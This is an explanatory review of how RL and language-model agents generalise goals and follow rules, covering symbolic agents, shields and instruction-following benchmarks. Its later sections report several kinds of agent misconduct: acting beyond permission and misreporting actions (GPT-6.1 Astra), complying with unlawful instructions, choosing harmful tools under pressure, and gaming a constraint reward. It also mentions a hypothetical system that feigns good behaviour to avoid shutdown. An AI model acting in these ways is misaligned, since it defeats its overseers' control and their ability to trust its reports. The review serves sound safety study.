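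People had one advantage in the comparison, because they had just practised for half an hour and could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' weights were fixed. This makes the size of the gap uncertain, but it can hardly explain why an agent that scored 27 in moving traffic scored nothing when all the cars had stopped. Delfosse and Blüml, the study's corresponding authors, list it as a preprint presented at two workshops in 2025.

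A drop in score also doesn't show what the agent had learned. Blüml and colleagues take the drops as evidence of shortcuts, and in *Pong* there is direct evidence of one. In *Boxing*, the red player may simply have confused the network, which would be incompetence rather than a shortcut. In *Kangaroo*, the player is supposed to rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys earns more points, so agents learn to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The fault there was in the reward, and removing the monkeys took away the agents' main source of points. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, can happen even when the reward is correct.

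### Whether "goal" is the right word

A sceptic can object that none of these agents has a goal in the usual sense. Running right and jumping over obstacles might just be a habit, and calling it a goal suggests that the agent wants to reach the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues' own results give this objection some support. Their CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest near the wall at the end of the level, and seeing a coin did not noticeably change it. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the agent's single goal were to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The critic's estimates fit the goal of reaching the wall, but the actor's behavior fits the goal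 of moving right, so it is hard to name one goal for the whole agent.

The maze is better evidence that the agent has a goal. To reach the top right corner of an unfamiliar maze, an agent often has to move away from it first, so one that only had a habit of going up and right would get stuck.

Shah and colleagues avoid the problem by defining "goal" loosely. In their sense, an agent has a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, even if it has no inner representation of the goal or desire to achieve it. This makes the definition usable, but the definition also covers things that few people would say have goals. One of their examples is an image classifier that learned to detect snow instead of wolves, because all the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. In the world with monsters and shields, the agent's behaviour fell somewhere between two goals.

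Even in this loose sense, the word "goal" helps predict what an agent will do. The sphere-visiting agent skilfully followed an anti-expert into one penalty after another, as we would expect if its goal was to follow its partner. If it were merely broken, we would expect it to score around zero. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can therefore do more harm than an incompetent one.

Some arguments need more than this loose sense of "goal", though. Shah and colleagues also imagine a powerful system that pursues an unintended goal but behaves well in training because it knows people would otherwise shut it down. Such a system would have to represent its goal and plan around its own training, and their experiments don't show an agent doing either. They acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how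 common it is.

### What each remedy requires

More varied training has the best evidence of any remedy. It worked for the coin and the shields, but in both cases the researchers already knew what to vary. A designer who doesn't suspect that the agent is following its partner has no reason to add unreliable partners. Shah and colleagues note that any real training environment has many features that never change, and that people have often missed the important ones even in the much simpler task of image classification.

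When revealing levels are rare, how training selects levels starts to matter. Suppose the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, and an agent that always runs right never touches it there. The agent still earns an average of 9.99 out of 10, so it can gain almost nothing by learning about the coin. But its regret, the difference between the best possible reward and its own, is 10 on each of those levels, so a method that picks levels with high regret will select them repeatedly. The archive of tasks on which AdA fell furthest short of its potential worked on a similar principle, although its purpose was to make training efficient.

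However, regret is difficult to estimate when nobody knows the best possible score. A regret-based method can also select only from the levels that the designer's software can generate. For the sphere-visiting agent, that software never generated a partner who went the wrong way.

Another approach is to keep track of all the possibilities that training leaves open. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns how to book flights from the choices of a user called Alice. It scores each flight by giving a weight to each of three features, which are the cost, the number of stops and whether the flight is at night (1 if it is, 0 if not). It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes higher costs, stops and night flights. The assistant has found the weights 1, −5 and 2. The table applies both sets of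 weights to one of Alice's choices and to a new pair of flights added here for illustration.

| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with the assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's choice | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New flight A | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New flight B | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

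Both sets of weights explain why Alice chose the first flight. Given the new pair, the assistant would book the expensive night flight, which she would like least. If it had kept both sets, it would have found that they ranked the new flights differently and could have asked her.

Many sets of weights fit Alice's choices, so an assistant that asks her whenever those sets lead to different decisions will interrupt her constantly. If it averages them instead, its decisions depend on the probability it initially assigned to each set. For a large neural network, representing every solution that fits the training data also takes a lot of computation.

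A less demanding version trains several networks from different random starting weights and asks for help when they disagree. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained from different random starts behaved the same way. A group of such CoinRun agents would probably all run past the coin, and their agreement would look like confidence. The group would be useful only if at least one agent had learned to go for the coin, and ordinary training does nothing to encourage this.

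## Agents with explicit symbols built in

In 2016, Garnelo and colleagues proposed a hybrid system that changes the agent's design by giving it explicit symbols. The argument for this is that rules with variables can apply to new objects. In "if X is a monster and X is near, move away from X", X can stand for any monster, so an agent that stores this rule can apply it to a monster it has never met. A plain network may also learn to treat all monsters alike, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

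An agent of this kind first turns the picture into a list of objects. It then describes them with predicates, which are properties or relations that are either true or false, such as on(a, b) for "block a is on block b". Finally, it applies rules to these facts to choose an action. These action rules are part of the agent's policy and differ from the rule that defines success. In most of the experiments, the agent learns or adjusts its action rules while the task stays the same.

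### The prototype of 2016

Garnelo and colleagues built a small system of this kind for a game in which the player moves a plus sign around the screen, gaining 1 point for each cross and losing 1 for each circle. A convolutional network, trained on 5,000 random unlabelled images, finds the objects, and a program sorts them into types by comparing the activity they cause in the network. The program also tracks each object from one frame to the next and records its position relative to its neighbours.

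The agent learns a separate table of values for each pair of object types, such as "plus sign and circle". Each entry estimates the expected reward for a move, such as moving left, when a circle is at a certain distance in a certain direction. For each possible move, the agent adds up the entries for all nearby objects, then takes the move with the highest total. What it learns from one circle therefore applies to every circle, wherever it is.

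When the objects formed a fixed grid, a DQN agent did better than the prototype. DQN found a diagonal route that touched only crosses, while about 70% of the objects the prototype collected were crosses. When the game placed the objects at random, the prototype again reached about 70%, and DQN stayed near 50%, the chance level. The result was the same when both agents trained on the grid and then played random layouts.

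DQN trained for only 100,000 steps, so it may have failed on random layouts simply because it needed more training. Its failure after training on the grid is more informative, because the diagonal route already earned the maximum score there. The prototype ignored distant objects, which made learning faster but could leave it trapped among circles.

### From four blocks to seven

In the prototype, the designers fixed the form of the agent's knowledge. In *Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang and Luo (2019) let the agent find its own logical rules for moving blocks. Its three tasks were to stack scattered blocks into one column (STACK), spread a column over the floor (UNSTACK) and put one particular block on another (ON).

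Software generates many candidate rules from templates, each with a trainable weight. Every fact has a confidence between 0 and 1. If two rules support the same conclusion with confidences a and b, the conclusion gets a + b − ab, so two rules at 0.5 give 0.75. All of these calculations are smooth, so training on reward can adjust the rule weights the same way it adjusts a network's.

For STACK, the agent learned rules that amount to "move a clear block from the floor to the top of a column at least two blocks high". The rules refer to no particular block, so they work for any number of blocks. However, they don't cover the start of the task, when every block is on the floor and there is no such column, so the agent moves at random until it happens to make one.

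Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Symbolic Rules for Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the tests with an agent that needs no templates. The agent uses attention to pick out chains of predicates, such as "X is on Y and Y is on Z". Both teams trained with four blocks and compared their agents with a small plain network. An agent receives a reward of 1 for finishing and loses 0.02 per move. A return of −0.98 means it ran out of time.

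| Task and number of blocks | Best possible | Jiang and Luo, logic | Jiang and Luo, plain network | Ma and colleagues, logic | Ma and colleagues, plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSTACK, 4 (training) | 0.940 | 0.937 | 0.940 | 0.939 | 0.934 |
| UNSTACK, 5 | 0.920 | 0.915 | −0.980 | 0.919 | 0.900 |
| UNSTACK, 7 | 0.880 | 0.868 | −0.980 | 0.864 | 0.762 |
| STACK, 4 (training) | 0.940 | 0.910 | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.937 |
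| STACK, 5 | 0.920 | 0.891 | −0.980 | 0.917 | −0.980 |
| STACK, 7 | 0.880 | 0.828 | −0.980 | 0.826 | −0.923 |
| ON, 4 (training) | 0.920 | 0.915 | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.512 |
| ON, 5 | 0.900 | 0.890 | −0.980 | 0.888 | −0.910 |
| ON, 7 | 0.860 | 0.844 | −0.980 | 0.798 | −0.980 |

The logical agents did well throughout. The plain network's results differ between the two studies, probably because the training differed. Jiang and Luo always started a task from the same position, so the network could succeed by memorising three or four moves, and its training never included the fifth, sixth and seventh blocks. Ma and colleagues drew the four training blocks at random from all seven and used a different learning algorithm. Their network could solve UNSTACK with taller columns, but it still failed when the four blocks started in two columns, a problem that takes only two moves.

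Jiang and Luo's other environment also suggests that their plain network did poorly because its training lacked variety. In this environment, the agent must cross a 5 × 5 grid without falling off a cliff. Without wind, the network failed from every new starting point. When wind sometimes blew the agent downwards, the network beat the logical agent from all three new starting points (0.836 against 0.726 from the top left, for example). The wind probably made the agent practise on more of the grid. The network still failed on larger grids, where the logical agent scored 0.345 and 0.506.

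These experiments are a weak test of rule following because Jiang and Luo changed the starting position and the size of the problem but never the goal. In ON, the goal is a fact, goalOn(a, b), and an agent with variables ought to follow goalOn(c, d) just as well. *Symbolic Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) calls the usual block tasks trivial compared with its own, in which any arrangement of blocks can be the goal.

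### Mixing logic with a neural policy

Logical rules suit decisions such as "go to the ladder" better than the split-second timing needed to punch a monkey. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *BlendRL*, therefore run two policies side by side. A neural policy receives the pixels and a logical one receives a list of objects. The agent's final policy is a weighted average of the two:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

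In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, one action rule is "go right if the player is left of a ladder and on the same floor". Small functions turn the objects' coordinates into degrees of truth. If "same floor" is 0.9 and "left of the ladder" is 0.8, the rule gives "right" a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If "on the ladder" is 0.3, the rule for climbing gives "up" a score of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The logical policy then turns these scores into probabilities. If no other action is possible and the rules have equal weight, the probabilities are about 61% for "right" and 39% for "up".

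Another set of rules, the blending rules, determines β. These rules favour the neural policy when a monkey or coconut is close and the logical policy when nothing is around. Both policies and the blending rules are trained together on reward, with a penalty that discourages the agent from relying on only one policy. When Shindo and colleagues replaced the blending rules with a neural network, the average return fell by about half in both games they tried.

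The table gives scores on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100. The NUDGE agent had the same action rules as BlendRL but no neural policy during play.

| Game | PPO | DQN | NUDGE | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 26.1 | 98.4 | 112.1 | 474.4 |
| Seaquest | 14.8 | 61.3 | −3.6 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 28.4 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 48.4 |

*Seaquest* shows why combining rules with a neural policy helps. The submarine has to shoot sharks, collect divers and surface for oxygen. Surfacing without a diver reduces the reward, so PPO learned to shoot sharks and never to surface. BlendRL's rules made the submarine collect divers and surface for air, while its neural policy shot the sharks.

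The 474.4 needs some caution because Shindo and colleagues removed the falling coconuts from *Kangaroo* and repeated the first stage, so the human score may not be comparable. Their PPO agent was also weak. It scored 790 points to BlendRL's 12,619, but Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent, which trained for longer, scored 13,525 in the original game. The stronger evidence for BlendRL is that it still earned some reward after the researchers removed the enemies or barrels, while PPO earned none. However, BlendRL's results varied a lot between runs.

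### Reward machines

An agent can also have an ordinary neural network and keep the symbols outside it. A reward machine, which Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an automaton that gives the agent reward as a task advances. For "red, then blue, avoiding green", it can use the same four states as a DeepLTL automaton, such as "red reached", but each transition between states also has a reward, which the agent receives when the machine makes that transition. The agent's network gets the machine's current state as an input.

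The machine speeds up learning because the agent can reuse its experience. If the robot enters blue before red, it gets no reward, but the learning algorithm can look up the reward the same move would have earned in the state "red reached" and learn from that too.

A designer may want to reward the agent for reaching red, but extra rewards can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the reward at each step. Suppose Φ is 0.5 for "red reached" and 0 for the other states, and γ is 0.998. The robot gains 0.499 when it reaches red, then loses 0.001 at each step until it finishes or fails, when it loses 0.5. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets feedback earlier.

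As with LTL progression, the agent needs no memory of its own to track the task, as long as the environment's state and the machine's state together determine what can happen next. If there are also finitely many states and actions, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the basic learning algorithm converges on the policy with the highest expected discounted return. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks. It also covers only the reward that the machine gives, so it is no use if the labels are wrong or the designer has specified the wrong machine, and it does not limit how often the agent enters green.

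Dylan, a related system introduced in *Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025), uses a logical planner to plan subgoals such as "get the key" and "open the door". The agent earns a bonus for reaching them in the planned order, and the bonus shrinks as time passes. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO learned the task only with these bonuses. However, the bonuses do not follow the potential-based formula, so they can change which policy is best. The grid has an open blue door as well as a locked red one, and if the planner chose the red door, the agent could learn to fetch a key it doesn't need.

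Dylan can also act as a planner that combines ready-made skills for new tasks. It reached the goal without passing through a trapped door in 98.2% of runs, compared with 42% for PPO. But PPO was trained only to reach the goal and received no indication that the task was different, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a network can follow a new rule.

### Shields

A shield checks the agent's actions and blocks those that could lead to a violation of a safety rule. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. The designer supplies the rule and a simplified model of the environment, and an algorithm computes the shield from them before training begins. The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions at each step, or replace a dangerous action after the agent chooses it.

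The shield has to act before the last step into green, because by then the agent may be unable to stop. For example, a robot that moves three cells per step and can slow down by only one cell per step each time will cover 2 + 1 = 3 more cells before it stops. If green is three cells ahead, no action can keep it out. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the forbidden states and marks every state from which the environment could force a violation, whatever the agent did. The shield blocks any action that might lead to a marked state.

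A shielded agent is guaranteed never to break the safety rule, in training or afterwards, if the labels are correct, the model includes everything the environment can do, and the agent starts in an unmarked state. This guarantee does not depend on the agent's goal, so it would hold even if the goal had misgeneralised. The shield also prevents the agent from trading a small risk of entering green for a faster run.

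However, a shield can enforce only rules whose violation shows up at a definite moment. It can keep a robot out of green but cannot make it visit red. The guarantee also fails if the model leaves something out. If the floor is wet and the robot brakes more slowly than the model allows, the shield will let it go too fast. A designer can add wet floors to the model, but the shield will then slow the robot down on dry floors too, unless it can tell wet floors from dry ones.

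### Who supplies the symbols

Most of these agents received their symbols ready-made:

| Agent | Source of the objects and facts | Source of the action rules or plan |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and Luo's | Hand-written program | Learned, from templates |
| Ma and colleagues' | Assumed to be available without error | Learned |
| BlendRL | Existing object detector for Atari games | GPT-4o, from sentences written by people; weights learned |
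| Dylan | The environment | GPT-4o, corrected by people |

Shindo and colleagues tested the effect of an incomplete object list by hiding each object from a trained BlendRL agent with a probability of 10% to 50%. The agent's performance dropped considerably. If the list leaves out an enemy, the blending rules may give control to the logical policy when the agent needs the quick reactions of its neural policy.

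An agent cannot learn a rule that needs a predicate it lacks and cannot derive. Jiang and Luo had to supply "top(X)", meaning that nothing is on X, because their logical language has no "not" and so cannot derive it from "on". Without it, no amount of training would have produced a rule that picks out clear blocks. Shindo and colleagues deliberately did not mention shooting when they had the rules for *Seaquest* written. NUDGE, which had only those rules, scored 64 points, fewer than random play (215.5). BlendRL's neural policy made up for the missing knowledge, but that policy is an ordinary network and can learn shortcuts like any other.

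Shindo and colleagues present BlendRL partly as a way to avoid the need for an expert by using a language model, but their prompts already contain the strategy in English, for instance that the player should go right to the ladder when the player is to its left on the same level. GPT-4o mostly had to translate such sentences into logical notation. In ten attempts per game, it always succeeded when given at least three examples of the notation. With one example, it succeeded once in *Seaquest* and nine times in each of the other games, and with none it always failed.

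GPT-4o also wrote the functions that calculate degrees of truth, and at least one of them looks wrong. As printed in the paper, the function for "close by" gives 0.5 when two objects touch and nearly 1 when they are ten pixels apart, so it increases with distance. The code the researchers ran may be different. But such an error is easy to miss, because the rule "use the neural policy if a monkey is close by" still reads correctly. Ye and colleagues had people check and correct GPT-4o's rules for Dylan, and list this as a limitation. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but someone still has to check that each predicate means what its name suggests.

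An agent could instead invent its symbols. *From End-to-end to Step-by-step* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes A2RL, which starts from pixels and has no predefined predicates. When its current plan keeps failing, it explores at random, groups the new situations it encounters and adds them to an automaton as a new stage of the task. In a world with a key, a locked door and a goal, the stages come to correspond to getting the key, unlocking the door and reaching the goal. The system identifies a key by its effect, which is to open a blocked path. Wang and colleagues report better generalisation than ordinary deep RL. But the method works only if random exploration sometimes gets past each obstacle, which becomes unlikely when a task has many steps.

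### Symbols that networks learn

The opposing view is that a network can learn to use variables without built-in predicates or rules. Webb, Sinha and Cohen tested a partial version of this idea in 2021. Their network stores each image in memory with a second vector that serves as its label. The decision-making part receives only the labels, so it can learn rules such as "the first and third are the same" but nothing about what the images look like. After training on a handful of shapes, the network applied such rules almost perfectly to new shapes, while other networks did much worse. The network learned its rules from examples, but the designers built in the separation between labels and images.

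In 2025, Wu, Geiger and Millière found that a standard transformer can learn variable binding without that help. They trained one from scratch to give the value of a variable in short programs with lines such as "a = 5", "b = a" and "c = b". At first the network guessed. It then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the beginning of the program, and eventually learned to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. By altering the network's internal activity, the researchers showed that it used parts of that activity as a memory for looking up each variable's value.

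Yang, Campbell and colleagues found a similar mechanism in large language models the same year. Given patterns such as "cat dog cat, sun pen sun, hat box", a model should continue with "hat". In a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, some attention heads in the early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, in effect as A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in later layers retrieve the word that has that role. When the researchers copied the activity of these heads from one prompt into another, the model's answer changed as this account implies.

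These results are strong evidence against the claim that variables have to be built in. They are weaker evidence against the 2016 criticism of deep RL, because all three sets of networks learned from correct answers or from predicting text, and reward gives an agent much less information about what it should have done. For agents trained from scratch by reward, the closest evidence still comes from León and colleagues, whose networks applied "not" to new objects, though nobody examined the networks' internal workings. An agent built on a language model may inherit a mechanism like the one in Llama, in which case its designers don't need to supply predicates.

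Even if networks can learn their own symbols, built-in symbols have the advantage that people already know what they mean. A person can read BlendRL's rules before the agent acts and correct any that are wrong. By contrast, Yang and colleagues needed careful experiments to identify the roles of a few heads in one simple kind of task. A shield requires as input the facts that hold at each step, and a network's internal variables cannot provide them until someone has established what the variables represent.

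## Whether capable agents keep to the rules they are given

BlendRL's users can read its rules before it acts. With an agent built on a language model, users usually have only the instructions they wrote and a record of what the agent did to judge whether it will follow the instructions next time.

### Three ways to break a rule

Suppose a company's agent is instructed to "ask a manager before paying more than £500", and it pays an £800 bill without asking. It may have misread the rule, for example by applying the limit to each line of the bill. It may have lost track of the rule, which appeared 200 messages earlier. Or it may have represented the rule correctly at the time and paid anyway, because the manager was away and the supplier was about to stop deliveries.

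Agents misread rules or lose track of them because they lack some ability, so a better grasp of language or a better memory should make these failures rarer. Acting against a rule that the agent still represents doesn't come from a lack of ability, so a more capable agent could do it just as often, or more often if it is better at finding ways to finish the job. This doesn't require hostility, since a robot that cuts along the edge of green to save time is only maximising its return.

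The payment record looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, an experimenter can ask the agent what the rule requires for this bill, repeat the rule just before the payment, or rerun the task with the manager available. If the agent answers correctly, it probably didn't misread the rule. If a reminder stops the payment, the agent had probably lost track of the rule.

The results can still be ambiguous, because an agent can state a rule without using it to choose its actions. Chen, Liu and colleagues reported such cases in 2026 in REDAgentBench, a collection of attacks on agents that can use files, email and banking services. In a minority of the violations that the services' records confirmed, the agent had stated the relevant rule before breaking it. Most violations did not recur when the researchers replayed them with a reminder immediately before the harmful action. An agent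 can therefore have a rule in its recent text and still give it too little weight when it acts, which is something between forgetting the rule and disobeying it. The finding about stated rules comes from a single model, so other agents may behave differently.

### From ability to trust

The argument that people can trust a rule-following agent with a written objective needs five premises:

- The written rule covers what its author wants.
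- The agent can work out what the rule requires, even if the rule or the situation is new.
- The agent keeps applying the rule until the task is over.
- The agent obeys the rule even when breaking it would help to finish the task or earn more reward.
- The situations in which people tested the agent resemble those it will meet in use.

Experiments with held-out rules mostly test whether an agent can work out a new rule and keep track of it. An agent without that ability can obey only by luck, or because a safeguard such as a shield stops it from breaking the rule.

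An agent can also avoid causing harm because it lacks the skill to cause it. Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing* describes RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlled the same pair of robot arms. Each model received five dangerous instructions, such as putting a power bank in water, and attempted each one 20 times. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of the 100 attempts and refused 20 on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra completed 60 and refused two. MolmoAct2 completed only six, but it has no way of refusing in words, so its failures are not evidence of caution, and it would probably do more harm if its motor control improved.

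A capable agent can understand a rule perfectly and still break it when that helps. It may also understand that people want it to obey, but it can use the same understanding to find a loophole. Most of the experiments with small robots could not test well whether capable agents keep to their rules, because an agent that entered green lost a point and the episode ended. Obeying the rule was therefore nearly always the best way to earn reward. By contrast, an agent that pays invoices may face no penalty if nobody notices the violation.

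The first and last premises can fail no matter how well the agent behaves in tests. A rule may leave out something its author cares about, and goal misgeneralisation can stay hidden until the agent meets a new situation.

### Long instructions with many conditions

Agents in practical use often have much longer instructions than the robot in the zone world. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined the standing instructions of 50 agents, including the coding assistant Cursor, with user requests to make 707 test instructions. These average 1,723 words and contain about 12 constraints each, for instance on the format of the answer or the tools the agent may use. Programs checked some of the constraints, GPT-4o checked others, and the two together checked the rest.

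The best of the 15 models, o1-mini, satisfied 59.8% of the constraints. No model satisfied every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions, and the models almost never satisfied them all when an instruction exceeded 6,000 words. GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval, an older test with short instructions, but 58.5% on this one. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores do not show how well current agents would do.

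The models did especially poorly on conditional rules, such as "if the output exceeds 100 words, include the keyword 'paper'". o1-mini satisfied only 37.5% of these. Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that four models had failed and reran the test without the "if" part. In more than 30% of these cases the model then complied, which they took to mean that it had misjudged whether the condition applied. In the rest, the model failed even without the condition, so the problem was in following the constraint itself. The test does not show whether the model had misunderstood the constraint or overlooked it among the others.

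When models broke rules about tools, they mostly used a forbidden tool or left out a required one. Models that reason before they answer left out required tools more often, perhaps because they relied on their internal knowledge. About a quarter of the instructions also contained rules about other rules, such as a rule for which one takes priority. Models did worst when such a rule required them to follow only one particular constraint.

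A language model tested on company policies may have read similar documents in training. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), by Panavas, Minus and colleagues, addresses this problem in 65 professional tasks. Experts adapted real policies into ten handbooks, and each task uses its own altered version, so an agent that acts on the usual policy, or on a version it remembers, will break the one it was given. Read to Fight Monsters similarly changes its manual every game, but these handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages. Their rules also depend on one another. To carry out a procedure from one section, the agent may need to look up who can approve it in a second, which template to use in a third and the deadline in a fourth.

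### Rules that a program can check

Some rules, such as "answer in at most five sentences", are easy to check automatically, so developers can use them to reward models during training. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied how well models generalise from such training in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. The IFEval test contains 25 types of constraint, and many models, including some small ones, scored over 80% on it. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to every question, for a test called IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

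The researchers conclude that most models overfitted to the 25 constraint types in IFEval. But they chose the new constraints partly for difficulty, so the lower scores alone cannot show how much of the drop comes from overfitting.

The training experiment gives better evidence because it compares the same model before and after training. An 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 was trained by reinforcement learning on the 25 old constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The model earned reward when a program confirmed that its answer satisfied the constraints. AlpacaEval 2 measures the general quality of a model's answers.

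| Version of the model | IFEval (trained types) | IFBench (held-out types) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Reward for constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Reward for constraints and answer quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Rewarding the model for following some constraints therefore made it better at following others it had never trained on, though it still failed more than half of those. *VerIF* (2025) similarly reports that a model trained on five kinds of constraint, such as length and style, also improved on most of the other kinds in IFEval.

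The range of values each constraint took in training also mattered. In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it with limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on a separate range like this did consistently worse than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test range did at least as well as those trained on the test range alone.

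Answer quality can drop, as it did here, when the reward covers only the rule. One prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, five keywords and some highlighted text. The trained model responded by repeating the five keywords over and over in bold type. This differs from goal misgeneralisation because the reward itself did not depend on whether the model had answered the question.

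Pyatkin and colleagues tried to correct this by having a second model rate the answers. An answer that satisfied the constraints gained an extra point if its rating was high and lost half a point otherwise. This restored most of the answer quality, but the gain on held-out constraints shrank from about 19 points to less than five. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from answers that satisfied the constraint but did the task less well.

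### Everyday errands

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on 100 everyday tasks based on requests people had made to personal assistants, such as choosing a restaurant or booking a clinic appointment. The agent works among a median of 188 files, some of them out of date or misleading. In November 2026, the researchers ran 12 models in up to five harnesses, making 53,100 attempts in total. An AI judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, graded 90 of the tasks against lists of correctness and safety criteria, and programs graded the other ten.

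The agents failed at least one safety criterion in 15.7% of attempts. Even when an agent met every correctness criterion, it failed a safety criterion 9.9% of the time. In the clinic task, for example, a private calendar entry helps the agent choose a suitable time, but it must not reveal the entry in its reply. A user who checked only the appointment would not notice a violation.

Agents that completed more tasks mostly had fewer safety failures. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 completed the most tasks and had the lowest rates of safety failure, from 9.4% to 12.2%. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the weakest models, had safety failures in 24.4% of attempts. Gemini 4 Carbon was an exception, with the fourth-best completion rate but safety failures in 20.6% of attempts. The harness had little effect on safety, although it had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores.

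These figures mix broken rules with incomplete work. The most-failed safety criterion among the tasks selected for publication requires a plan for a child's school pickup. Agents failed it in 79.5% of attempts, but an answer that never mentions the pickup also fails. Six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group can be failed by omission in this way. Others involve clearer harm. In one freight task, 40.3% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment. The requests are short, with a median of 43 words, so the agent has to infer some of what it must not do.

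The judge also made mistakes. Human graders confirmed 81 of its 84 passes on safety criteria but only 10 of its 17 failures. The judge found failures on 6% of individual safety criteria. If all its verdicts were wrong at the rates the graders found, the true figure would be about 7%, because passes are so much more common that missed failures would outnumber false ones. The sample is too small for a firm estimate.

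In a task about planning a dinner party, agents often missed an explicit instruction. The user asked for one restaurant and the names of the files that settled the budget and timing. The agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agents had not named the files. GPT-6.1 Sol made this mistake in eight of nine attempts in the Codex harness and in one of nine in OpenClaw. The model could evidently follow the instruction, so the harness must have affected how often it did.

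### When the task requires breaking a rule

An agent in ShellBench can finish every task safely, but the Aithos Foundation (2026), a Dutch nonprofit, tested agents in situations where this is impossible. Its tool, LARA, gives an agent a simulated job with email, customer records and other tools, and instructions it cannot follow without breaking European law. The ten scenarios cover data protection and the EU's AI Act. A second AI system plays the users and pushes the agent towards the violation. Three AI judges decided whether the agent broke the law, and human experts, including lawyers, corrected the verdicts where necessary.

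In more than 3,000 runs, 12 models obeyed the law between 7% (Kimi K2.6) and 54% (Claude Opus 4.7) of the time. In one scenario, an elderly woman contacts customer service because routine notifications from her device worry her, and the agent has instructions to sell upgrades to every customer. In another, a manager asks for an overview of how engaged the staff are, based on their messages, which the AI Act treats as forbidden emotion inference. Daan Henselmans, Aithos's research director, told Raconteur that no model ever refused either task. Claude Opus 4.8 led the later leaderboard of 8 June, reproduced in MolTrust (2026), with 63%.

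LARA measures whether an agent will refuse an instruction because of a more important rule that nobody mentioned. The agents were not told to obey the law, and the only written rules they had led to the violation, so an agent that followed its written instructions perfectly would have scored zero. The AI system that applied the pressure could also read the agent's private reasoning and adjust its strategy. Aithos warns that these percentages do not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

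Still, the results include clear cases of agents that recognised a problem and went ahead. Opus 4.7 raised ethical concerns about profiling employees' emotions, then profiled them anyway, citing the manager's authority. In every run of a scenario about financial data, it questioned its instructions to hide the company's data partners, but it still followed them in 8% of runs. Aithos plans to test agents that are explicitly told to obey the law, which would show how much of the problem comes from the lack of that instruction.

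An agent may also break a rule because the permitted method does not work. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) describes PropensityBench, which gives an agent a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. On average, models chose the harmful tool 18.6% of the time without pressure and 46.9% of the time under pressure. For OpenAI's o3, the rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5%. It reached 40.3% when the harmful tool had an innocent-sounding name, even though the agent still had information that the tool was harmful. o3 seems to have relied partly on alarming words as a cue, a shortcut like those agents learn in games. These models are also old now, but the experiment shows how much a violation rate can depend on test conditions.

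### A model that did not stay within its scope

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In internal tests, it sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. It also gave inaccurate accounts of its actions more often than its predecessor did.

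According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had improved in other ways and was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before it had finished. Jain said it is hard to balance keeping an agent within its permitted scope against letting it push through obstacles. An agent that has learned to keep going can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle. Training that rewards finished tasks will encourage it to get around missing permissions as well as ordinary obstacles unless the reward distinguishes between them.

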